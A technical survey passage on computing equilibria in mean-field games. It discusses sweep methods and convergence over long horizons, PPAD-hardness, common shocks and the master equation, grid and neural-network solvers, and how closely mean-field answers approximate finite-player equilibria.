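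Mirror descent, like fictitious play, reaches exploitability $\varepsilon$ in a number of sweeps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ when payoffs are monotone and transitions do not depend on the population, according to *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024). Both results again treat the sweeps as continuous. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) gives a variant whose intermediate guesses need not satisfy the forward equation. However, it requires a stronger form of monotonicity, which must also hold for guesses that no strategy could produce.

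### Contraction over long horizons

With a longer horizon, each sweep takes more computation, and an iteration that converged can start to diverge. In a one-period upgrade game, each sweep near the equilibrium multiplies the size of the error by 0.50. The factor is 0.64 with two periods, 0.99 with ten and 1.01 with 11, so plain iteration no longer settles at the equilibrium with 11 or more periods. The factor approaches 2 as the horizon grows, because a mistaken belief about the final reward changes behaviour in every period and the changes add up. Damping with $w=1/2$ still works at every horizon, because each sweep near the equilibrium then leaves at most half the error.

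The general bounds have the same problem. Let $L$ be the factor by which a gap between two population distributions can be multiplied in one period. If two strategies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every period, the populations they produce can differ after $t$ periods by a constant times

$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{t-1}).$$

This grows in proportion to $t$ when $L=1$ and exponentially when $L>1$. The backward pass then adds up the resulting payoff errors over all remaining periods. Even with $L=1$, the guaranteed factor for a whole sweep can grow like $T^2$, which is why many convergence theorems require either a short horizon or very weak interaction between players. Monotonicity requires neither, and the upgrade game is monotone at every horizon, including those where plain iteration fails.

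Discounting can stop the errors from adding up. Yan, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games*, combine it with entropy regularisation in games with finitely many states and actions. Their condition is simplest when transitions do not depend on the population. Let $q$ be the fastest rate at which a player can leave a state, $\delta$ the discount rate, and $K$ a measure of how strongly payoffs respond to the population distribution. If $\delta>4q$ and

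$$\frac{2qK}{\tau\big(\sqrt{\delta-2q}-\sqrt{2q}\big)^2}<1,$$

then plain iteration converges to the only equilibrium of the regularised game, whatever the horizon. The left-hand side also bounds the factor by which the error shrinks per sweep, in a suitably weighted measure of distance. The number of sweeps for a given accuracy in that measure then does not grow with the horizon, and the total work is linear in it.

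For one set of constants, Yan and colleagues calculate that the factor rises from 0.39 at a horizon of 5 to 0.56 at 10, 0.66 at 20 and 0.71 at 100, and then levels off. But one of these constants is lower than their definitions allow. With the lowest permitted value, the limit is 0.83, which still gives a contraction.

The condition on discounting is strict. A player who leaves a state at rate $q$ stays there for $1/q$ on average, and with $\delta=4q$ a payoff that far ahead has less than 2 percent of the weight of a payoff now. Few economic models have players this impatient relative to how quickly they can change state. Adding discounting to a game that has none is a poor way around this, because Yan and colleagues' error bound for doing so grows with $\delta T^2$. With $\delta=1.5$, $q=0.15$, $\tau=1$ and payoffs (including the entropy bonus) of at most 1, the bound exceeds the largest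 possible distance between two strategies by the time the horizon reaches 3.

Yan and colleagues note that contraction does not require such a high discount rate in discrete time. *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms in Multi-Population Discrete-Time Regularized Mean-Field Games* (2026) gives a condition for regularised games with several classes of players that is also uniform in the horizon. Guo and Laurière point out that contraction arguments are not inherently limited to short horizons, since extra assumptions about a game's structure remove this limit in some continuous-time models.

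### Why no method is fast in every game

Yardim and colleagues prove that some such conditions are unavoidable. Without them, finding a mean-field equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. No known method does that in time polynomial in the size of the game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even with two periods and transitions that do not depend on the population.

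One of their proofs turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Suppose the row player has $K_1$ strategies and the column player $K_2$, with payoffs $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The mean-field game has two starting states, each holding half the population, and one further state for every strategy. In the first period, players in the "row" half each choose a row strategy and move to its state, and players in the "column" half do the same with column strategies. In the second period, a player in the state for row $i$ receives

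$$\frac12+\frac12\sum_j z(\text{column } j)\,A_{ij},$$

and column players receive the corresponding amount with $B$. The shares of the two halves in each state now play the role of mixed strategies. If nobody in the row half can gain by choosing differently, those shares are a best reply to the column half, and vice versa. When both players have equally many strategies, an equilibrium of the mean-field game with exploitability $\varepsilon$ gives an equilibrium of the original game in which neither player can gain more than $8\varepsilon$.

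Matching pennies, for example, becomes a game with six states, in which half the population wants to match the other half's choice and the other half wants to differ. It is easy to solve and satisfies monotonicity. For this construction, the monotonicity sum depends only on how $A+B$ varies with the two players' choices. In a zero-sum game, $A+B$ does not vary, so the sum is always zero. In a general game, the sum is positive for some pairs of distributions and negative for others. This fits with the fact that linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time, while general two-player games are PPAD-complete.

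In this construction, payoffs are linear in the shares, but the required accuracy $\varepsilon$ is part of the input, so a method whose running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ might still exist. A second proof rules out such a method, unless every problem in PPAD is easy, when payoffs may also involve products, maxima and minima of shares. It shows that the problem is then hard even when the permitted exploitability is a fixed constant divided by the number of states. The proof encodes a circuit whose outputs can feed back into its inputs. Each node has its own group of players, who choose between states 0 and 1, and the fraction choosing 1 represents the node's value. Suppose a node should equal the sum of two others. State 1 has the higher payoff if too few players choose it, and state 0 has the higher payoff if too many choose state 1. In equilibrium the fraction must therefore be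 close to the sum, so finding an equilibrium means solving the whole circuit.

Neither proof relies on a long horizon. With two periods, a sweep is trivial and errors have no time to build up. The difficulty comes from the number of states and from payoffs that make the groups' choices depend on one another in complicated ways. Neither proof settles whether a long horizon can make a game with only a few states hard. Since each sweep takes polynomial time, no method based on sweeps can guarantee a polynomial number of them for all games unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and a particular model of firms or drivers may be far easier to solve.

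In the stationary version of a game with no last period, the forward pass has to find a distribution that a given strategy keeps unchanged. Yardim and colleagues prove that this step alone is PPAD-complete when transitions depend on the population, even though it involves no optimisation.

### Games that meet neither condition

A program can still try these methods on any game and check the result. For any strategy, a forward pass gives the population path. One backward pass then gives the best possible payoff against that path, and another gives the strategy's own payoff against it. The difference between the two payoffs is the strategy's exploitability. If it is close to zero, the strategy is an approximate equilibrium, whether or not a theorem predicted it.

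Some methods have guarantees without contraction or monotonicity, but they have other drawbacks. Laurière and colleagues describe one that stores every best reply found so far, looks for the best mixture of them, and adds a best reply to that mixture. It reaches an equilibrium in every finite mean-field game, but finding the right mixture may itself be hard, and there can be as many as $A^{dT}$ deterministic strategies to add. With five actions, ten states and 100 periods, that is $5^{1000}$. Guo, Hu and Zhang proposed another method in 2022 that treats the search for an equilibrium as an optimisation problem. Yardim and colleagues note that its guarantee applies only if the starting guess is close enough to a solution.

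One can also settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Muller and colleagues suppose a mediator draws a strategy at random and recommends it to the whole population. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendation and always use some other strategy. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because no player can gain by deviating even after hearing the recommendation. For instance, if drivers must all keep to the same side of the road, the mediator can toss a coin and announce "left" or "right", and nobody has a reason to disobey.

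Muller and colleagues prove that mirror descent and a modified fictitious play approach coarse correlated equilibria in every game they consider, with no condition on crowding or the horizon. A mediator picks a strategy from a past iteration at random and recommends it to everyone, so the iterations can produce a usable answer even if they never converge. This suits a navigation app that can send all its users the same advice. It is a less natural prediction for competing firms, which usually have no mediator and may not legally be allowed one.

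## When the population path stays random: common shocks and large players

The mean-field reduction follows a single population path because the players' independent randomness averages out. Common shocks, such as a recession or a change in the law, do not average out, and neither do the moves of a player large enough to affect everyone else. In both cases the population can follow many paths, and an equilibrium strategy must specify what to do on each of them.

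### A coin toss in the upgrade game

Suppose the upgrade game has infinitely many players, and everyone sees a fair coin toss before each period. After heads, the period goes ahead as usual. After tails, the supplier is out of stock and nobody can move.

Let $b$ be the probability of moving in the first period after heads, and $a$ the probability in the second period if both tosses are heads. As before, $a=(1-b)/(3-b)$. In the first period, a player must allow for an even chance that the second toss is tails, in which case the reward in New stays at $1-b$. The equilibrium condition is therefore

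$$b=\tfrac12\Big(a-\tfrac{a^2}{2}\Big)+\tfrac14(1-b),$$

which gives $b\approx0.291$ and $a\approx0.262$. The population can end up in four different places:

| First toss | Second toss | In New after period 1 | In New at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 29.1% | 47.7% |
| Heads | Tails | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Tails | Heads | 0% | 33.3% |
| Tails | Tails | 0% | 0% |

A player in Old who sees heads in the second period should move with probability 0.262 if the first toss was heads, but 1/3 if it was tails. The date, the player's state and the current toss are the same in both cases, so the strategy must also depend on the share of players already in New, or on the past tosses that determine it. In experiments on three larger games, Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, found that strategies that ignored the population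 distribution also failed to reproduce the equilibrium.

### The tree of shock histories

With a two-valued shock in every period, there are $2^T$ possible histories after $T$ periods, or 1,048,576 for $T=20$. The final distribution of players usually depends on the order of the shocks as well as the number of heads. In the example, heads followed by tails leaves 29.1 percent of players in New, and tails followed by heads leaves 33.3 percent. If only the number of heads mattered, 20 periods would produce 21 final distributions.

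A sweep can still find the values and distributions, but it has to cover every history in the tree. In a game with ten states and five actions, each history takes about 500 multiplications. At a billion multiplications per second, a 20-period sweep takes about a second and a 40-period sweep takes nearly 13 days. Without the shocks, a 40-period sweep would take 0.02 milliseconds.

The exact recursion avoids this growth because it merges histories. If two sequences of shocks lead to the same count vector and the same current shock, the players face the same future, so one table entry covers both. This assumes that the chances of the next shock depend only on the current one. The work still grows linearly with the horizon. The three-player upgrade game with coin tosses needs 12 entries per period, twice as many as without them, or 240 entries for 20 periods.

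In the infinite population, the share of players in each state can take any value, so two histories rarely lead to the same distribution, and the mean-field version can become larger than the exact game. With 100 other players, five states and a two-valued shock, the exact table has about 46 million entries per period. Summed over all periods, the mean-field tree has fewer entries than the exact table for horizons of up to 26 periods and more for longer ones.

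Theorists have used such trees in existence proofs, where their size does not matter. *Mean field games with common noise* (2014) replaces a continuous common shock with a finite number of outcomes, which makes it easier to apply a fixed-point theorem. The fourth level of refinement has 16 time steps with four outcomes each, which gives $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, histories.

### Limiting the number of shocks

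The tree is much smaller if shocks are rare. *Finite State Mean Field Games with Common Shocks* (Neumann and Seifried, 2024) studies continuous-time games where shocks arrive at random times. A shock can move players to other states, or change their payoffs and the rates at which they switch states. The equilibrium depends on when each past shock happened.

Neumann and Seifried first allow at most $n$ shocks. Given the population's behaviour, a player's values after all $n$ shocks satisfy ordinary differential equations with no further jumps. Those values enter the equations that hold after $n-1$ shocks, and so on back to the start. The population's equations run forward, so the whole system still has to be solved together. For short horizons, it has a unique solution, which repeated sweeps will find.

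Players who use this solution, computed with $n$ shocks, when the number of shocks is unlimited can gain at most $Lc^n$ by deviating, where $L$ is a positive constant and $c$ is less than 1. Each additional shock in the calculation therefore reduces the bound by a fixed proportion.

In discrete time, limiting the number of shocks helps when shocks are rare. With 20 periods and at most three shocks, there are 1,351 possible histories instead of about a million. If a shock has a 5 percent chance of happening in each period, more than three occur only 1.6 percent of the time. The limit would suit natural disasters or surprise tax audits, but it would be useless for the coin toss, because more than three of 20 tosses almost always come up tails.

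### The master equation

The mean-field game can also merge histories if its strategy responds directly to the population distribution. The master equation does this by treating the distribution $z$ and the current shock $s$ as part of the situation a player faces. Let $q(s'\mid s)$ be the probability that shock $s'$ follows $s$. In discrete time, the value function satisfies

$$V(t,x,z,s)=\max_a\Big\{r(x,z,s,a)+\sum_y p(y\mid x,a,z,s)\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s)\,V(t+1,y,z',s')\Big\},$$

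with next period's distribution given by

$$z'(y)=\sum_x z(x)\sum_a\alpha(a\mid t,x,z,s)\,p(y\mid x,a,z,s).$$

After the last decision, $V$ equals the final payoff $g(x,z)$. Past shocks do not appear because they matter only through $z$ and $s$. If there are no shocks and players choose their transition probabilities directly, the equation for $V$ is the mean-field equation of Höfer and colleagues.

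A program solves the master equation backward from the last period. Each step requires a fixed point for every $z$, because the strategy $\alpha$ determines $z'$, which affects the best choice of $\alpha$. In this respect, the master equation is more like the exact recursion than a sweep, where the path is given in advance.

Once the program has $V$ and $\alpha$, it can find the path from any starting distribution without further sweeps. It looks up the strategy at the current distribution, uses the second equation to find the next distribution, and repeats. For example, suppose 20 percent of players are already in New when the original upgrade game begins. The strategy at that distribution is to move with probability 0.211, which raises the share in New to 36.9 percent. At 36.9 percent, the probability of moving is 0.240, and about 52 percent end up in New. With common shocks, the program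 draws a sequence of shocks and follows the same steps to find the path for that sequence.

*Numerical Methods for Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control* (2021) describes the solutions of the forward-backward system as the characteristics of the master equation, the curves along which the master equation's solution can be traced. Each solution computed by sweeps follows one of these curves.

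### The cost of a grid

A computer cannot store $V$ for infinitely many distributions. The standard remedy is a grid, for example of all distributions whose shares are multiples of 5 percent, with interpolation between them. By the formula for count vectors, the number of grid points is the same as the number of ways to arrange 20 players:

| States | Distributions on the grid |
|---|---|
| 3 | 231 |
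| 5 | 10,626 |
| 10 | 10,015,005 |
| 15 | 1.4 billion |
| 20 | 69 billion |

A fixed grid spacing also becomes less accurate as the number of states grows, because the rounding errors in the shares add up. Keeping the total error constant requires a finer grid with each added state, which makes the number of grid points grow exponentially with the number of states.

Cohen, Laurière and Zell (2024), in *Deep Backward and Galerkin Methods for the Finite State Master Equation*, put the practical limit for conventional grid methods at three states. That seems strict for a discrete-time game with a coarse grid, since five states need only about 10,000 points. But 15 states need too many points on any useful grid.

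A grid merges nearby distributions, so the work again grows linearly with the horizon. The choice between a tree and a grid therefore depends on whether the game has many periods or many states. With ten states, a two-valued shock and 5 percent spacing, the tree is smaller up to 28 periods and the grid is smaller after that. For the upgrade game, which has only two states, a grid is better except at very short horizons.

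### A large player

A dominant firm or a government can change everyone else's situation by itself. Suppose that, in a version of the upgrade game without coin tosses, a large firm enters New between the two periods with probability 1/2 and halves the reward there for all the small players. In equilibrium, small players move with probability 0.199 in the first period. In the second, those still in Old move with probability 0.286 if the large firm has stayed out and 0.167 if it has entered.

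The share of small players in New is 19.9 percent in both cases, so even a strategy that responds to the whole distribution of small players would not distinguish between them. Small players must also track the large firm's state. The final share in New is about 43 or 33 percent, depending on what the large firm does.

So far the large firm acts like a common shock. If it can choose when to enter, it will also consider how small players respond. Here its entry makes them less likely to move, which leaves New less crowded. The mean-field reduction removes this deterrence motive for small players but not for a large one.

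*Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players* (Carmona and Wang, 2018) sets out the general model in continuous time. The large player's strategy depends on the time, its own state and the distribution of small players. A small player's strategy depends on these and on its own state. As the number of small players goes to infinity, their distribution converges to a limit that is still random, because it depends on the large player's past path.

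Carmona and Wang first work out two best replies. The large player replies to the small players' common strategy, knowing that its own moves will shift the distribution. A single small player, whose own effect on the distribution is zero, replies to the large player and to the other small players. They then look for an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. The players choose simultaneously, unlike in some earlier models, where the large player commits to a strategy and the others follow.

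They prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. One is that small players cannot leave a state once its share falls below some threshold, so no state can ever empty. This limits where the result applies, since firms often abandon an old technology completely.

One large player with two states only doubles the size of a grid for the master equation. Several large groups that each act as a unit are much harder to handle. *Mean-field games among teams* (Subramanian, Kumar and Mahajan, 2023) studies competition between teams such as rival ride-sharing companies. Each team has many members who follow a common strategy, so changing it shifts the team's whole distribution. Every member's strategy must therefore respond to the distributions of all the teams. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of distributions for each team, just as the numbers of count vectors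 multiply across separate classes in the exact method. With two teams of ten states each, a grid with 5 percent spacing has about $10^{14}$ combinations.

### Reacting to a few numbers

Players may not need the whole distribution to make good choices. Households deciding how much to save, for example, care about other people's wealth only because it affects wages and interest rates. In the 1990s, the economists Krusell and Smith used this idea in a model where households face a common productivity shock and forecast prices from moments of the wealth distribution, such as its mean.

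The method stores a strategy that depends on a household's own state, the chosen moments and the shock, and a rule that predicts the next moments from the current ones. A program solves for the strategy, simulates the economy, fits the prediction rule to the results, and repeats until the rule stops changing. Households cannot respond to information that the moments leave out. For example, an economy where everyone has middling wealth can have the same mean as one split between rich and poor. If the mean is the only moment used, a household with the same state and shock must behave the same way in both economies, even if the two will develop differently.

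*Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces moments with current prices and drops the prediction rule. The program stores a table of actions for each combination of a household's own state and current prices. It draws random sequences of shocks, follows the full wealth distribution along each one, and adjusts the table to raise households' average lifetime payoff. Sampling the shocks avoids the tree, and the program still averages exactly over each household's independent randomness.

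Households' expectations in this solution match what happens on average at the prices they see, but they could forecast better if they also used the distribution. Economists call this a restricted perceptions equilibrium. It requires less than a mean-field equilibrium, in which players use all available information.

Yang and colleagues solved the Krusell-Smith model in 55 seconds on one graphics processor. A model in which households save by trading bonds took about 75 seconds, and one with slowly adjusting prices took about three minutes. The organisers of a journal's special issue had earlier asked several teams to solve the bond model, but dropped it from the project when none succeeded.

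For the Krusell-Smith model, the results closely matched those of a method that uses the full distribution. Letting households also see past prices made no meaningful difference. This is good evidence that current prices are enough in that model, but it does not show that they would be enough in a financial crisis, where it may matter a lot who holds the debt.

### Adding memory

Past prices may help when current prices give too little information. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Yang and colleagues to strategies that respond to the history of public information. A recurrent neural network summarises that history in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates as each observation arrives.

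All players share the same public history, so the program still has to track only a distribution over their current states. If strategies also depended on private histories, it would have to track a distribution over those histories, whose number grows exponentially with time. Leaving private histories out means that players cannot learn from their own past experience. Wibault and colleagues argue that this is a small loss in many settings, since an investor's own past trades teach them little about the economy that they couldn't learn from the history of stock prices.

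In one test game, a beach bar may close halfway through. Players want to be near the bar while it is open but not right beside it when it closes. They see the players' average position but not the time or whether the bar has closed. Players with memory learned to move away just before the possible closing time, but those without memory did not.

The program learned about ten times as fast as methods that also sample individual players' moves. In all three test games, its exploitability was the lowest or second lowest. Wibault and colleagues measured exploitability against a deviating player with perfect information, so the figures may overstate how far the strategies are from equilibrium. They have not proved that the method converges, but it did in every experiment.

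In the savings game, which lasts 128 periods, the methods with and without memory had similar exploitability, but only players with memory spent their wealth towards the end. A two-valued shock in each period would give about $3\times10^{38}$ histories, too many for any program to search.

### Watching only the dominant firms

In an industry with a few leaders and many small firms, a firm's strategy can depend on its own quality level and the leaders' levels. This extends oblivious equilibrium, where firms ignore all their competitors' current states. With 40 quality levels and two leaders, a strategy table has 64,000 entries, compared with 40 for an oblivious strategy and about $4\times10^{16}$ for an exact one in an industry of 20 firms.

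Firms ignore temporary changes among the small competitors. They may also misjudge the lasting effects of a leader's past behaviour. For example, if a leader has just fallen back after years of dominance, there may be unusually few small firms left, but firms whose strategies depend only on current quality levels cannot account for this.

*Approximation Methods for Large Dynamic Stochastic Games* compares existing approximations and finds that none is best in every respect. Methods that change the equilibrium concept generally do better than those that keep it and sample from the possible states. The article also proposes a method in which players move one at a time, in an order they do not know beforehand. This method is more accurate than all the existing ones it tests and still runs very quickly, which is consistent with what Doraszelski and Judd found for firms that take turns.

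### Neural-network solvers

A neural network can approximate $V$ for every distribution without a grid. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a program tunes until the formula nearly satisfies the master equation. Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to do this in continuous time. The first trains a separate network for each of many short time steps, working backward from the final payoff. The second trains a single network for all times by picking random times, states and distributions and reducing the difference between the two sides of the equation.

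Each of their networks has four layers of 60 nodes, or roughly 12,000 weights when there are 15 states. A grid with 5 percent spacing would need 1.4 billion points. However, the user gives up a guarantee that the values are accurate everywhere.

For games that satisfy the monotonicity condition, Cohen and colleagues prove that if the two sides of the equation never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the single network's error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. But a program can check the difference only at a finite number of distributions. When it checks $K$ random ones, the error in its estimate of the largest difference shrinks like $K^{-1/(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the number of states. The number of checks needed for a given accuracy therefore grows exponentially with the number of states, even though the network has few weights. With 15 states, halving the error in the estimate takes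 $2^{14}$, or 16,384, times as many checks.

In tests, the running time of the backward method rose roughly in proportion to the number of states, up to 15. The two methods also agreed closely on average in a game with two states, provided the time steps were short. These results are encouraging, but the problems are fairly easy because the test game lasts only half a unit of time, has no common shocks, and heavily penalizes large variations in players' switching rates.

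Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025) include common shocks in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*. They use a version of mirror descent to train a network that takes the population distribution and the full sequence of past shocks as inputs and returns a score for each action. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially, but each period adds only one input because the network can apply what it has learned from some histories to others.

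Wu and colleagues compared this network with one that did not receive the distribution as input, using a range of starting distributions. In a version of the beach bar game, including the distribution reduced exploitability, which is zero at an exact equilibrium, from 61.7 to 22.1. In two games where players spread out to avoid crowds, it fell from 163 to 78 and from 160 to 60.

Adding the population distribution to the network's inputs worsened the result in a game where players try to stay near the population's average position. The network without the distribution reached zero, while the one with it only got down to 8.2. The equilibrium strategy in that game hardly depends on the distribution, so the additional inputs gave the network more to learn without any benefit.

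The shocks in these experiments were also simple. The beach bar example had one random event halfway through, and the game about staying near the average used two preset sequences of shocks. A tree with two branches would have covered either case, so the results give little evidence of how well the network handles a new shock in every period.

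## How close the mean-field answer is to the exact equilibrium

Industries and road networks have finitely many players, so a mean-field solution is always slightly wrong for them. The error can be measured by the exploitability of the mean-field strategy when a finite number of players use it, or by the distance between the mean-field solution and what players do in the exact equilibrium. Either error can be small while the other is large.

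In the upgrade game, suppose the other players use the mean-field strategy, so they move with probability 0.238 in the first period and 0.276 in the second, whatever the counts. The reward in New falls linearly with the share of the others who are there, so only the expected share matters, and it doesn't depend on the number of players. If the tagged player ignores the counts too, the mean-field strategy is therefore exactly optimal, even with three players. The tagged player can gain only by looking at the counts before the second period and moving more often when few others have moved. That gain depends on the variance of the share that has moved, and this variance is proportional to $1/N$.

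| Other players | First-period probability, exact | Expected payoff, exact | Exploitability of the mean-field strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2733 | 0.1492 | 0.0091 |
| 10 | 0.2448 | 0.1354 | 0.0018 |
| 100 | 0.2385 | 0.1330 | 0.0002 |
| Infinitely many | 0.2379 | 0.1327 | 0 |

With two opponents, a player can raise its payoff by about 7 percent by deviating from the mean-field strategy. The exact equilibrium differs from the mean-field answer by more than that, with a first-period probability 15 percent higher and a payoff 12 percent higher. All these gaps shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so the mean-field answer is a good approximation with ten opponents and an excellent one with 100.

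### How sampling noise builds up

Random deviations matter this little in only a few games. In many, the population distribution affects how players move between states, so an early deviation can change the rest of the game.

Let $e_t$ be the expected gap between the actual and predicted distributions in period $t$, adding up the differences over all states. At the start, the gap comes only from the random draw of starting states. It is at most $c/\sqrt N$, where $c$ depends on the number of states. In each later period, $L$ multiplies the existing gap and the players' new random moves add up to $c/\sqrt N$ more:

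$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\frac{c}{\sqrt N},\qquad\text{so after } t \text{ periods the gap is at most}\qquad \frac{c}{\sqrt N}\,(1+L+\dots+L^t).$$

Suppose $N$ is large enough that $c/\sqrt N = 0.01$. If $L=1/2$, the bound never exceeds 0.02. If $L=1$, it reaches 0.21 after 20 periods. If $L=2$, it reaches 1.27 after six periods, and the largest possible gap between two distributions is 2.

A wrong distribution affects a player's payoff in two ways. It changes the payoff in the current period, and it can send the player to a different state, which affects every later period as well. Adding up both effects over the whole game, Yardim and colleagues prove in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that the exploitability of a mean-field equilibrium in the finite game is at most a constant times

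$$\frac{T^2(1-L^T)}{(1-L)\sqrt N}.$$

If $L$ is below 1, the bound scales like $T^2/\sqrt N$. If $L=1$, it scales like $T^3/\sqrt N$. If $L$ is above 1, it grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of players must grow at least like $L^{2T}$ to keep it fixed. A sweep takes the same time for any number of players, but with a long horizon its answer may be reliable only for a very large population.

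The cubic bound is far too pessimistic when $L=1$, which covers all games in which transitions do not depend on the population. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 in each period and the game lasts 100 periods. Ignoring the constant, the bound falls below 1 percent of the largest possible total payoff only with $10^{12}$ players.

A more direct argument gives a much better bound. Players who use the mean-field strategy ignore the counts. If transitions don't depend on the counts either, no player's path depends on anyone else's, and the population in any period is $N$ independent draws. Its expected gap from the mean-field prediction is at most $\sqrt{d/N}$ in every period, so noise from early periods does not build up. The exploitability is therefore at most a constant times $T/\sqrt N$. Since the total payoff also grows with $T$, the number of players needed to keep exploitability below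 a given fraction of it does not depend on the horizon.

### A game that needs exponentially many players

When transitions do depend on the population, the exponential growth can actually occur, as Yardim and colleagues show with a game that has six states and two actions.

Two of the states are called Left and Right, and each player starts in one of them with equal probability. Players there choose action A or B, and the other four states record which side each player was on and what it chose. In the next period, every player goes to Left or Right again, and a new round begins. The probability of going to Left is the same for everyone, whatever they chose. This probability is 1/2 if exactly half the players were on the left in the last round. Each percentage point above or below half changes it by eight percentage points, until it reaches 1 or 0.

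The main part of the reward for action A is the share of players on the player's own side, and for B it is the share on the other side, both divided by the larger of the two shares. With an even split, this part equals 1 for both actions. A small bonus for the less popular action then makes choosing A and B with equal probability the only mean-field equilibrium. In the infinite population, the split stays exactly even.

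With 10,000 players, it is normal for 50.5 percent to start on the left. On average, 54 percent will be there in the next round, then about 82 percent, and then everyone. After that, A yields 1 and B yields 0, but players who use the mean-field strategy still choose B half the time. A player who always chooses A instead gains about 1/2 per round, or $T/4$ over a long game of $T$ periods. Adding players barely helps, because even with a million, when the typical starting imbalance is a tenth as large, everyone ends up on the same side after four rounds instead of three.

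By the theorem, for any horizon $T$, either $N$ is at least of order $2^T$ or the exploitability grows in proportion to $T$. The constants are loose. With 10,000 players, the lower bound in the proof becomes positive only after more than 100 periods, although in the rough calculation above the approximation starts to fail within ten. The finite game is not especially hard to play well, since the proof suggests that one fixed rule, used in every period, has an average exploitability per period of at most order $(\log N)/T$. The mean-field calculation misses this rule because it leaves out uneven splits.

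An eightfold response to a small imbalance is extreme, but milder amplification is common. Early in an epidemic, for example, each case leads to several others, so a chance difference in the number of cases grows with the epidemic. If an outbreak begins with a handful of people, chance may decide whether it spreads at all, however large the population. A model that predicts a single path will be wrong about many such outbreaks.

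A similar problem arises in games without a last period, where the mean-field solution is a single unchanging distribution. If no strategy lets gaps between distributions grow, Yardim and colleagues prove that the exploitability is at most of order $(1-\beta)^{-3}/\sqrt N$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. Without that condition, they construct games in which it falls no faster than

$$N^{-\log_2(1/\beta)}.$$

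With $\beta=0.95$, halving this quantity takes about 12,000 times as many players. With $\beta=0.99$, it takes more than $10^{20}$ times as many.

### Whether exact equilibria approach the mean-field one

These exploitability bounds assume that everyone else uses the mean-field strategy. In an exact equilibrium, the other players react to how many players are in each state, and each player takes those reactions into account. Showing that the exact equilibrium approaches the mean-field solution therefore requires a different argument.

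Gomes and colleagues proved in 2012 that, in continuous time, the error of the mean-field answer shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of players $N$ grows, if the game is short enough. Payoffs need not satisfy monotonicity, the condition that players prefer to avoid crowds. The proof requires that one player's move change everyone else's value by at most order $1/N$. Gomes and colleagues could guarantee this only for short games.

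*Analysis of a Finite State Many Player Game Using its Master Equation* (Bayraktar and Cohen, 2017) and *Convergence, Fluctuations and Large Deviations for Finite State Mean Field Games* (Cecchin and Pelino, 2017) independently removed the limit on duration. Both start from the master equation, whose solution $V(t,x,z)$ gives the mean-field value at every population distribution, and insert that solution into the exact Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

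If one of the other players changes state, the distribution changes by $1/N$. The resulting change in $V$ is its slope divided by $N$, with an error of order $1/N^2$. Since $N$ players could make such a move, the errors add up to order $1/N$. The mean-field value therefore almost satisfies the exact equation. Over the course of the game, this small discrepancy can grow only by a factor that does not depend on $N$. For any arrangement of the players, the average difference between their exact values and $V$ is at most

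$$\frac{C}{N},$$

where the constant $C$ can depend on the duration of the game.

The mean-field answer is less accurate for the population than for the values. Bayraktar and Cohen show that the population typically deviates from the mean-field path by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. The errors in the values are smaller because deviations in opposite directions largely cancel out on average, leaving the effects of the variance and of one player's influence on the others, both of order $1/N$. In the upgrade game with 10,000 other players, the share that moves in the first period typically differs from the mean-field prediction by about 0.4 percentage points, but the expected payoff differs by only about 0.000003.

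Bayraktar and Cohen also derive an equation for how the deviations evolve, with separate terms for new random moves, existing deviations that persist, and players' reactions. Suppose that, in a large upgrade game, the share still in Old after the first period is one percentage point above the prediction. If nobody reacted, the share would still be 0.72 points too high at the end. Because players see the counts and respond, the final deviation is only about 0.52 points. Reactions can make a population more predictable, although they would have the opposite effect in a game where players follow the crowd.

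Cecchin and Pelino study how closely individual players follow their mean-field behaviour by comparing each player with an imaginary one who experiences the same random events but responds to the predicted path instead of the actual counts. The expected difference at any given time shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many players. For the largest difference over the whole game, they prove a rate of only $N^{-1/9}$, and halving the difference at that rate would take 512 times as many players. The slow rate probably reflects the method of proof, because Bayraktar and Cohen show that the population's largest deviation during the game is of order $N^{-1/2}$.

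All these results require the master equation to have a smooth solution. One exists for any duration if the payoffs are monotone and both the payoffs and the switching costs are smooth enough. Both papers also assume that players can never reduce a switching rate to zero, so no state ever empties. That would exclude a continuous-time upgrade game, in which nobody can leave New. Cecchin and colleagues later pointed out that the convergence proof works without this assumption.

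### Several mean-field equilibria, one exact equilibrium

Convergence is more complicated when the mean-field game has several solutions, as in Cecchin and colleagues' game, where players want to end up in the majority. Each player is on one of two sides, A or B. Switching at rate $a$ reduces a player's payoff by $a^2/2$ per unit of time. At the end, each player on the larger side gains the difference between the two sides' shares of the population, and each player on the smaller side loses the same amount.

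Let $m_0$ be the size of the lead at the start and $S$ the total duration. The number of mean-field solutions rises from one to three at the duration, between 1/2 and 2, that satisfies

$$m_0=\frac{(2S-1)^2(S+4)}{27S}.$$

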